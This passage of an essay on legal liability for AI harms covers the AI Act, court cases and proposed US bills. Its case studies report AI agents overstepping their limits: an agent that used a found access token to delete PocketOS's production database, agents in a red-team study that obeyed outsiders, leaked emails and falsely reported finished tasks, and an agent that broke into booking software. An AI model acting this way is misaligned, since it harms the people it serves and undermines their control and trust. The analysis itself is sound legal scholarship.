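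Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a single rule, the "Downstream Principle". Under this principle, whoever accepts a service bears responsibility because they could have refused it. The company that builds an agent is responsible for acting on the model's output, the agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for the agent, and the end user is responsible for having used the whole chain of services.

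This simple rule rightly stops a deployer from blaming everything on its supplier, but it assumes that the recipient could have recognised a bad offer. The clinic needed to know that the model substituted medicines to refuse it for that reason, and the developer had withheld that information. Burgess accepts that negligence could shift the balance of blame, which in practice makes blame depend partly on what each party knew.

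### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly according to what each party controls. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any data it feeds in is relevant and representative. If a serious incident occurs, the deployer must tell the provider and the authorities.

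For the system that ranks bus drivers, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. The recruiter who reads the rankings has no separate duties under the Act, because the recruiter uses the system under the city's authority.

A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- modifies the system substantially
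- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the city retrained the ranking software on its own records, it would probably have modified it substantially. If it used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it would have changed the chatbot's purpose. In either case, the city would take on the provider's duties, and the original provider would lose them for that system. The original provider would normally still have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid much of the work by adding a sentence to its documentation. A small employer that pastes CVs into a chatbot may also take on a provider's duties without realizing it.

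The rule for general-purpose models is different. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Hardly any deployer will reach this threshold, and one that does has a provider's duties only for the modification. The test is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, since someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power.

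### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer can no longer withdraw it or see what people do with it, and can correct it only by publishing a new version and hoping that people switch. A developer that runs its model as an online service, by contrast, could stop the substitutions for every clinic at once.

Most of the control therefore passes to whoever runs the model. A capable deployer may benefit, because it can study the model, retrain it and keep a version it has tested, but a clinic without programmers gains very little.

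A developer that releases a model openly still controls the decision to publish and can test the model first. If its tests show that anyone could cheaply remove the safeguards, it should expect someone to do so. If developers were not held to that expectation, a company could escape responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away. But holding developers responsible for everything others do with their models would probably end most open releases, including harmless ones from universities. A reasonable division would hold developers responsible for what they knew or should have known at release, and anyone who modifies a model responsible for the changes.

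### Contracts that shift the cost

Suppose the child's treatment costs $40,000, and a court decides that the clinic and the developer are equally at fault. The clinic pays the family and asks the developer for $20,000. If their contract caps the developer's liability at the $600 in fees the clinic paid over the past year, and the court upholds the cap, the clinic recovers $600 and pays the other $39,400. The parents never agreed to the cap, so they may be able to sue the developer directly. But the contract might also require the clinic to reimburse the developer for such claims.

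A small clinic can seldom negotiate such contracts, so they reflect bargaining power more than control or knowledge. On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, lawyers advise employers who buy AI tools to check who must reimburse whom and whether they have a right to audit the product.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website said that the reduction was not available after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

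In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the case.

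All four principles support this result. The airline ran the chatbot, knew its own policy, benefited from the sale and could easily have corrected the answer. The tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between Air Canada and whoever supplied the chatbot, so the case offers little help in deciding how to do that. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

### Mobley v. Workday

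Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screen applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that the discrimination laws did not cover it.

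The relevant federal laws apply to employers and to their "agents". In law, an agent is someone to whom another party delegates a task, so the possible agent here is Workday, not its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to go ahead on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging that the software disadvantaged protected groups in practice.

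Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its hiring tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. The lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". The gap arises because one company has the knowledge and another has the power to hire, and a legal rule can close it. It differs from the gap Matthias described because the vendor knows exactly what its tool will do.

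In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age discrimination claim against Workday, and in December it approved a plan for notifying them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive reports that Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from unintentional discrimination. In June 2026 the court let most of the disputed claims proceed, including some under California law, according to lawyers at Duane Morris. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

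Treating the vendor as an agent does not release the employers from liability. It also gives applicants another party to sue, which is useful because an applicant rejected by 100 employers may find the common cause only at the vendor.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

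In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and the driver, McGee, 67%. Tesla blamed McGee, who had a foot on the accelerator. The families argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
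| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total compensation | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they are not reduced to match Tesla's share of the fault. McGee had settled with the families separately before the trial, and Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share.

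The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry.

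Florida's attorney general also wants the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million, reducing Tesla's total to about $170 million. If it were based on the full compensation, it would be $387 million, which is too high to reduce the punitive damages.

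Dividing fault by percentage avoids the all-or-nothing result of the Tempe case, in which the driver was convicted and prosecutors did not charge the company. But the 33% figure is more precise than the reasoning behind it, because jurors do not have to explain how they weighed a distracted driver against a flawed design. With the "responsibility tensor" proposed by Hu and colleagues, jurors would at least have to state their weights.

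### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its main database in nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours after the deletion.

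When the agent ran into a problem with its login details, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live data and, as far as PocketOS could see, the recent backups.

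The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed. He concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions by software took effect at once. Railway later recovered all the data and has since applied the same delay to deletions by software.

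| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | The model's training, including how readily it takes destructive steps | Trained it more effectively to stop and ask |
| Cursor, the tool maker | The software that turns the model's output into actions, and its safeguards | Blocked the command or required approval |
| Railway, the cloud provider | What tokens allow and how deletion works | Made narrow tokens the easy choice; delayed every deletion |
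| PocketOS, the customer | The agent's task, the files it could reach, and its own backups | Kept the token out of reach; stored a recent copy elsewhere |

Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised safeguards against destructive actions, and PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which did not stop it. Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, which lists the rules it broke. The confession, like other explanations models write of their own behaviour, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The command is much better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab agree on it.

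Railway seems to have had the easiest precaution to take. It had already built the 48-hour delay for its website, and it extended the delay to software within days. The delay would also have protected customers from their own mistakes, whether or not an agent was involved. Burgess's principle also points to Railway, because its system received the agent's request and could have refused it.

PocketOS is also partly to blame. Railway's documentation, according to Crane, stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so a company whose customers depended on this data should have kept another copy. The responsibility of Anthropic and Cursor is harder to judge, because Crane left the model's role for a later article, and neither his account nor Abdelwahab's shows how Anthropic had tested the model for this kind of behaviour or why Cursor's safeguards failed.

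The rental companies had no control over any of this and probably didn't know it could happen. They had paid PocketOS for a working booking system, so they can reasonably seek compensation from PocketOS first, much as Moffatt did from Air Canada. PocketOS can then try to recover its costs from Railway or Cursor, though how much it recovers may depend on its contracts with them.

### When someone other than the owner gives the orders

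All the instructions in the PocketOS case came from the company itself. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when other people can also talk to an agent. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the free software that MJ Rathbun ran on, and gave them email accounts, a chat service and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

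Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often acting as people with no authority over them. The agents obeyed many of these outsiders. One gave an outsider a list of 124 emails. Another refused a direct request for a social security number, but disclosed the number when asked for the whole email that contained it. Some agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

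The agents resisted other attempts, such as requests to forge an email's sender or tamper with stored messages. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures can happen and did not measure how often they do.

In one case used to discuss responsibility, an outsider asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it offered to reset its whole email set-up. It should have asked its owner to approve the reset, but it asked the outsider, who agreed. The owner lost access to email through the agent and had to reinstall the software, while the secret email remained in the online mailbox.

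Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the outsider, the agent, the owner, the makers of the framework or the model's developer. The outsider seems the clearest one to blame, having approved a drastic step that affected someone else's property, although here the outsider was a researcher testing the agent with the lab's agreement. The owner could have limited whose instructions the agent would follow.

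The framework's makers may deserve less blame than the paper's question suggests, because Shapira and colleagues say they themselves chose to give the agents unrestricted access to their virtual computers. However, they also note that OpenClaw can by default reach all the files and accounts on a personal computer where it is installed. Many owners will never change a default setting, so whoever chooses the default has much of the control.

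Owners also cannot solve the problem just by telling an agent to obey only them. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's messages and web pages as the same kind of text, and Shapira and colleagues argue that it cannot reliably tell which of them has authority. An owner who knows this should restrict what the agent can access, and a framework maker who knows it should build a check outside the model to verify who is giving the order. An owner who does not know has a better excuse, at least if the framework's makers did not mention the problem.

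## Liability rules for harm by autonomous systems

An owner who was not warned about an agent's weaknesses may have a good excuse for the damage it causes, but the victim still bears the cost unless the law makes someone else pay. Liability rules determine when it does, and some apply even when nobody deserves blame.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose the parents of the child who drank the wrong syrup sue. What they have to prove depends on the rule.

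| Rule | What the parents must prove | How autonomy makes this harder | How autonomy can make it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the illness | It is unclear which precautions are reasonable and which harms are foreseeable | An agent's logs may show earlier mistakes that someone ignored |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the illness | A learned tendency is hard to find and may not look like a defect | A court may infer a defect from an obvious malfunction |
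| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The defendant's activity caused the illness | Several companies' systems may have contributed | The parents need not show that anyone was careless |
| Employer's liability | An employee wronged the child while doing their job | Software is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong | If courts extended the rule to agents, the parents would not have to find fault with the company |

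Negligence is the usual rule for accidents. The parents have a good case against the clinic if its manager saw two wrong orders in the spring, and against the developer if it noticed the substitutions and told nobody. If both tested the agent carefully, the parents may get nothing.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone else. To win a negligence claim, the person removed would have to show that the user or the developer should have guarded against this. Few users would have thought of it, but a developer would find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in, now that several AI companies have disclosed break-ins by their own models. Each published incident therefore makes the next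 negligence claim a little easier.

Victims can sometimes show fault without knowing what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. This inference works well where everyone knows what the system should have done. It is less helpful when an agent buys a substitute for an out-of-stock product, because customers sometimes want that.

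Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct, but in the United States the difference is often smaller than it sounds. To prove that a design was defective, a victim may have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which comes close to proving negligence. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would let a court infer a design defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one, unless other causes fully explain it. Individuals and the federal and state attorneys general could sue in federal court, according to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

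Strict liability traditionally applies to activities such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. Someone whose tiger escapes has to pay for any injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI under current law, at least if they regard it as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

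An employer must pay when an employee carelessly injures someone while working, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a human purchasing clerk had carelessly ordered the strong syrup, the parents could have sued the clinic on this basis. Replacing the clerk with an AI agent may therefore leave the child with a weaker claim, which seems hard to justify. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and hold the people who use them to objective standards of conduct. A court could then ask whether the order would have been careless if a person had placed it.

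Employers can avoid liability for harm an employee causes while pursuing a project of their own. This exception would be awkward for autonomous agents, because a company could argue that any surprising act was outside the agent's job. The fitness-class agent broke into the booking system to do what its user had asked, so the exception should probably not apply in that case.

### Reasonable care as a calculation

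In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that someone is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

*B < P × L*

Suppose having a nurse approve orders costs the clinic $1,000 a year and would prevent a 5% yearly chance of an injury costing $40,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000, so the clinic is negligent if it switches off approval. If months of testing show the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is $400, so switching off approval is reasonable.

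Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. They usually consider what a reasonable person would have done, and the formula is one way of making that precise. For an autonomous agent, P is the hard number to estimate. The clinic can estimate from past orders how often its agent gets the strength wrong, but there are no past cases to count for something a new model has never done.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm it risks

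Even if everyone knew the probabilities, liability would not deter a company from causing harm that far exceeds its assets. Suppose an AI firm has $5 billion in assets and runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion. But the firm can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is at most 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million, one-twentieth of the expected harm.

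Now suppose the firm could halve the risk by spending $200 million on safety. This would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, so under Hand's formula a careful firm would spend the money. The table assumes that courts always discover who caused the harm and that spending the $200 million counts as reasonable care.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
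| Expected harm | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Firm's expected payment under strict liability | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Firm's expected payment under negligence | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

A firm that cares only about money would not spend $200 million under either rule. Negligence gives it the stronger incentive here, because a careful firm owes no damages, but $50 million is still far too little to justify the expense. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem", and replacing negligence with strict liability does not solve it.

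### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed making developers of advanced AI strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. His more original proposal covers harm so large that no court could make a company pay for it afterwards. The company would instead pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it.

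Suppose the weakness that creates the 1% risk of disaster also creates a 20% risk of a smaller accident costing $100 million, and that only one of the two can happen. The firm would pay for the smaller accident in full. For the disaster, it expects to pay $50 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, which leaves $950 million that it would never pay. A simplified version of Weil's calculation spreads this over the cases in which the smaller accident happens:

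*punitive damages = unpaid expected harm ÷ probability of the smaller accident = $950 million ÷ 0.20 = $4.75 billion*

With compensation, the firm would owe $4.85 billion after a smaller accident, which it could just afford. Before any accident, it expects to pay 0.20 × $4.85 billion + $50 million = $1.02 billion, which equals the total expected harm from both kinds of accident. If the $200 million precaution halves both risks, it now cuts the firm's expected payment by $510 million, so the firm has good reason to take it.

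American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement, because the aim is to make the firm take account of the whole risk, whatever its state of mind. Weil would also make the awards larger where the precautions that prevent small accidents would prevent disasters too. Where they would not, a firm could save money by preventing only the small accidents, and the disaster would remain just as likely.

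Punitive damages also fail if smaller accidents are rare. If their probability were 10% instead of 20%, the damages would have to be $9.5 billion, nearly twice what the firm owns.

Compulsory insurance would help. If the firm had to insure against the full $100 billion, an insurer would charge at least $1 billion. If the insurer could verify the precaution, it could cut the premium by about $500 million, so the firm would spend the $200 million on it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the firm before any harm occurred. Weil would require more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities.

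Another advantage of insurance is that victims of a disaster would receive money. Punitive damages for a smaller accident would normally go to the people injured in that accident, and the firm might have little left to pay the victims of a later disaster.

### Objections to Weil's approach

The first difficulty is proving how large the risk is. If the true risk of disaster were 0.1%, the correct punitive damages would be $475 million instead of $4.75 billion, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of ten. A jury would have to choose between their estimates with no past disasters to check them against. This is a strong objection to relying on the exact figure, but a weaker argument for awarding no punitive damages, since that treats the risk as zero.

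Companies might also avoid estimating their risks, because if a firm calculates a 1% risk of disaster, its opponents will show that calculation to a jury. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more if it had weighed costs against benefits before rejecting a safety improvement. Weil's scheme would probably need a separate duty to assess risks.

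The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are 47.5 times the compensation. In 2007 it held that a jury may not use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the case, who would include most of those threatened by an AI disaster. Weil's awards are meant to deter rather than punish, but it is far from certain that the Court would accept the distinction.

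Insurers may also be unwilling or unable to provide the cover, and no policy can compensate anyone for human extinction. Even a loss of $100 billion is comparable to what insurers worldwide have paid for all natural disasters in some recent years. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. American nuclear power companies partly solve this problem by buying private insurance and, after a serious accident, contributing to a shared fund, but the scheme caps their total liability, so the public still carries the largest risks.

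Critics of strict liability worry most that it will discourage innovation. A company that pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit may abandon a model that would have done more good than harm. This is a serious concern for a tool that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases. But liability only moves the cost of an accident from the victim to the company. If a product's benefits are valuable and hard to charge for, a government can subsidise it openly, which seems fairer than leaving injured people to do so. Compulsory insurance could still keep small firms out of the market, so it makes sense to require it only for the most capable systems.

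The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for US states from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. Its justification is that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure against such losses. Most developers could not either, which is why Weil combines strict liability with other measures.

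### The European Union's revised directive

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules will continue to cover products already on sale by then. Axios expects the revision to make claims over defective commercial AI software easier.

The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the product.

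A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts are to consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after it reaches the market. A manufacturer that still controls a product can also be liable for defects that appear later, such as those caused by its failure to supply a necessary security update. This rule fits AI models that developers run as online services, because the developers can change the models at any time.

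The rules on evidence may matter even more. If the parents present facts that make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, while protecting trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if any of the following applies:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
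- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the parents only have to show that a defect, or its link to the illness, is likely, without explaining how the model works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, but it can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Countries can remove this defence under certain conditions. Where the defence remains, a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap can still arise. The gap is narrow because the developer must prove that the knowledge did not exist anywhere, not just that its own engineers were surprised.

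The directive also prevents a manufacturer from limiting by contract what it owes an injured person, so a clause capping the developer's liability to the clinic at $600 would not affect the child's claim against the developer.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work at all. The child could claim, but PocketOS could not because it is a company. The bus driver whom the city's software ranked unfairly could not claim either, because discrimination alone does not count as damage.

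A second directive would have helped some of these people. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. The bus driver therefore has to rely on discrimination and liability laws that vary between countries. EU law is now much stricter on the makers of dangerous software than on the organisations that use software unfairly.

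### Two American bills

In autumn 2026 members of the US Congress proposed two quite different responses to harm by AI agents. One, the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, deals with hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the act's main provisions. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

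Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan differently, as liability for "reckless design" by companies and "reckless deployment" by users. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk, so a developer that never considered whether its agent could hack might not be reckless, but it would be liable under a test of what it should have known. Prosecutors would find the second test much easier to meet, but it is a low threshold for sending someone to prison, which Murphy has mentioned as a possibility for executives.

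Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if the developers took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. These include people such as the child, who never agreed to use the product.

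| Proposal | Who is liable | For what conduct or harm | Is reasonable care a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers | Lacking reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known that an agent could hack | In effect, yes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators | Knowing that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking | In effect, yes |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | No |
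| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers or sellers | Injury and certain other damage from defective products | No, but an undiscoverable defect can be |

The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help the child, since nobody hacked anything to order the syrup. Trahan's draft is broader and fits the argument that whoever profits from a risky product should pay for the harm. But it could make the developer carry the whole cost even if the clinic ignored the developer's clear warning and switched off every safeguard, which seems wrong. A workable law would let the developer recover some of that cost from the clinic.

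Under a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers, distributors and deployers could each have to pay the victim in full, and would then split the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses would be void, and no company could defend itself by arguing that its model acted on its own.

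At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended a position between the two congressional bills. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. Ohm also suggested letting people sue over hacking by AI agents instead of waiting for a prosecutor to act. Limiting strict liability to the worst injuries would address some worries about innovation, but it would exclude purely financial losses, which are probably the most common result of hacking.

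### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that nothing would do more for safety than making creators liable for what they build, Stanciuc reports. David Sacks has made a similar case.

There are good arguments for this view. Courts can deal with new technology without waiting for Congress, and lawsuits can address harms that no legislator thought of. Ohm told the same Senate hearing that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. State negligence law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could both apply to AI companies.

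But Bessent's statement describes a stricter law than the United States has. If Calo is right, creators are mostly liable only when someone proves they were careless. Taken literally, Bessent's statement supports something close to Trahan's draft. According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The Institute for Law & AI took a middle position in a 2023 statement to the Senate. It said existing law will work well in some respects, but may also penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation. It added that courts may be slow because they can decide only the cases in front of them.

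The administration's argument also depends on state law, which governs most American accident claims. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. If such a law also displaced ordinary state negligence claims, it would remove much of the liability the administration relies on.

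Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They are preparing legislation on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. They have not yet named a specific bill. News reports in October disagreed on whether Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. President Trump could also veto any bill that passes.

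The gaps remained on 2 December, when Rossini argued in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) that they are especially serious for developers of AI models.

### Compensation and blame

Suppose the clinic and the developer both took reasonable care, but a strict liability law makes the developer pay the family $40,000. Under negligence law, the family would get nothing. Strict liability is easier for victims because the court does not have to decide whether anyone behaved badly, so the payment does not mean that anyone did.

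The payment still has some moral significance. It is unfair for a company to keep the profits from a risky product while a child's family pays for the accidents, and compensation corrects that. It also fulfils part of the duty to repair that Goetze attributes to developers, but not other parts, such as apologising and explaining what happened.

Compensation can even make an explanation less likely. A company may offer a generous settlement on condition that the family keeps the details secret, so other clinics learn nothing about the substitutions. The Tesla trial in Miami produced a public finding on how fault was divided between Tesla and the driver. A confidential settlement would have given the families money without that finding.

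ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares three responses to harm by AI agents: lawsuits, immunity for companies that adopt safeguards, and compensation without proof of fault. A no-fault fund would probably pay the child's family fastest, but it would be the least likely to establish whether the clinic's manager had ignored earlier mistakes, unless it had investigators and published their findings.

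Paying for harm afterwards does not settle whether a company should be allowed to take a very large risk. The firm in the earlier example might buy full insurance for $1 billion, expect to earn $3 billion, and carry on. Under Hand's formula, this might be reasonable. But the people who could die never agreed to a 1% risk of disaster, and compensating their families would not change that. A government could forbid the activity or attach conditions to it, even if the company could afford to pay for the damage.

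## Whether an AI system could itself be held responsible

Existing liability rules make people or organisations pay for what an AI system does. Some philosophers and lawyers have asked whether the system itself could be held responsible instead. This could mean that the system deserves blame, which depends on what kind of thing it is, or that the law should treat it as a person, which depends more on how this would affect everyone else. The answers can differ. A company, for example, is a legal person that can own property and pay fines, but few people think it can feel ashamed.

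### What a system would need to deserve blame

We usually think blame is fitting only if its target understands moral reasons, can act on them, and can be affected by blame or punishment. Suppose the clinic's ordering agent can explain why a small child should not take syrup at five times the usual strength, and it checks patients' ages and changes its orders accordingly. It then seems to act on that reason, but it is much less clear how anyone could punish it.

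The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers do not even act in the full sense. On the standard account that Johnson uses, an action has five conditions:

- someone has beliefs, desires and an intention to act
- they do something outwardly
- their mental states cause what they do
- their behaviour has an effect
- the effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

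The clinic's agent meets the last four conditions, because its internal state leads it to place an order that makes a child ill. Johnson thinks it cannot meet the first, because an intention to act comes from freedom, which computers lack. Computers are still not morally neutral, because people build purposes into them, so Johnson would have us evaluate the designer, the system and the user together.

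Much depends on what freedom means. If it means that nothing earlier determined the choice, many philosophers doubt that people have it either. If it means being able to compare reasons and act on the result, a computer might have it one day. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises a more specific objection by Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, that engineers gave the machine its capacities and this undermines its autonomy. People don't choose their upbringing either, but a developer shapes a model far more deliberately than a parent shapes a child. The objection seems strong for traits that the developer selected and weaker for those nobody intended, such as a tendency to substitute one product for another.

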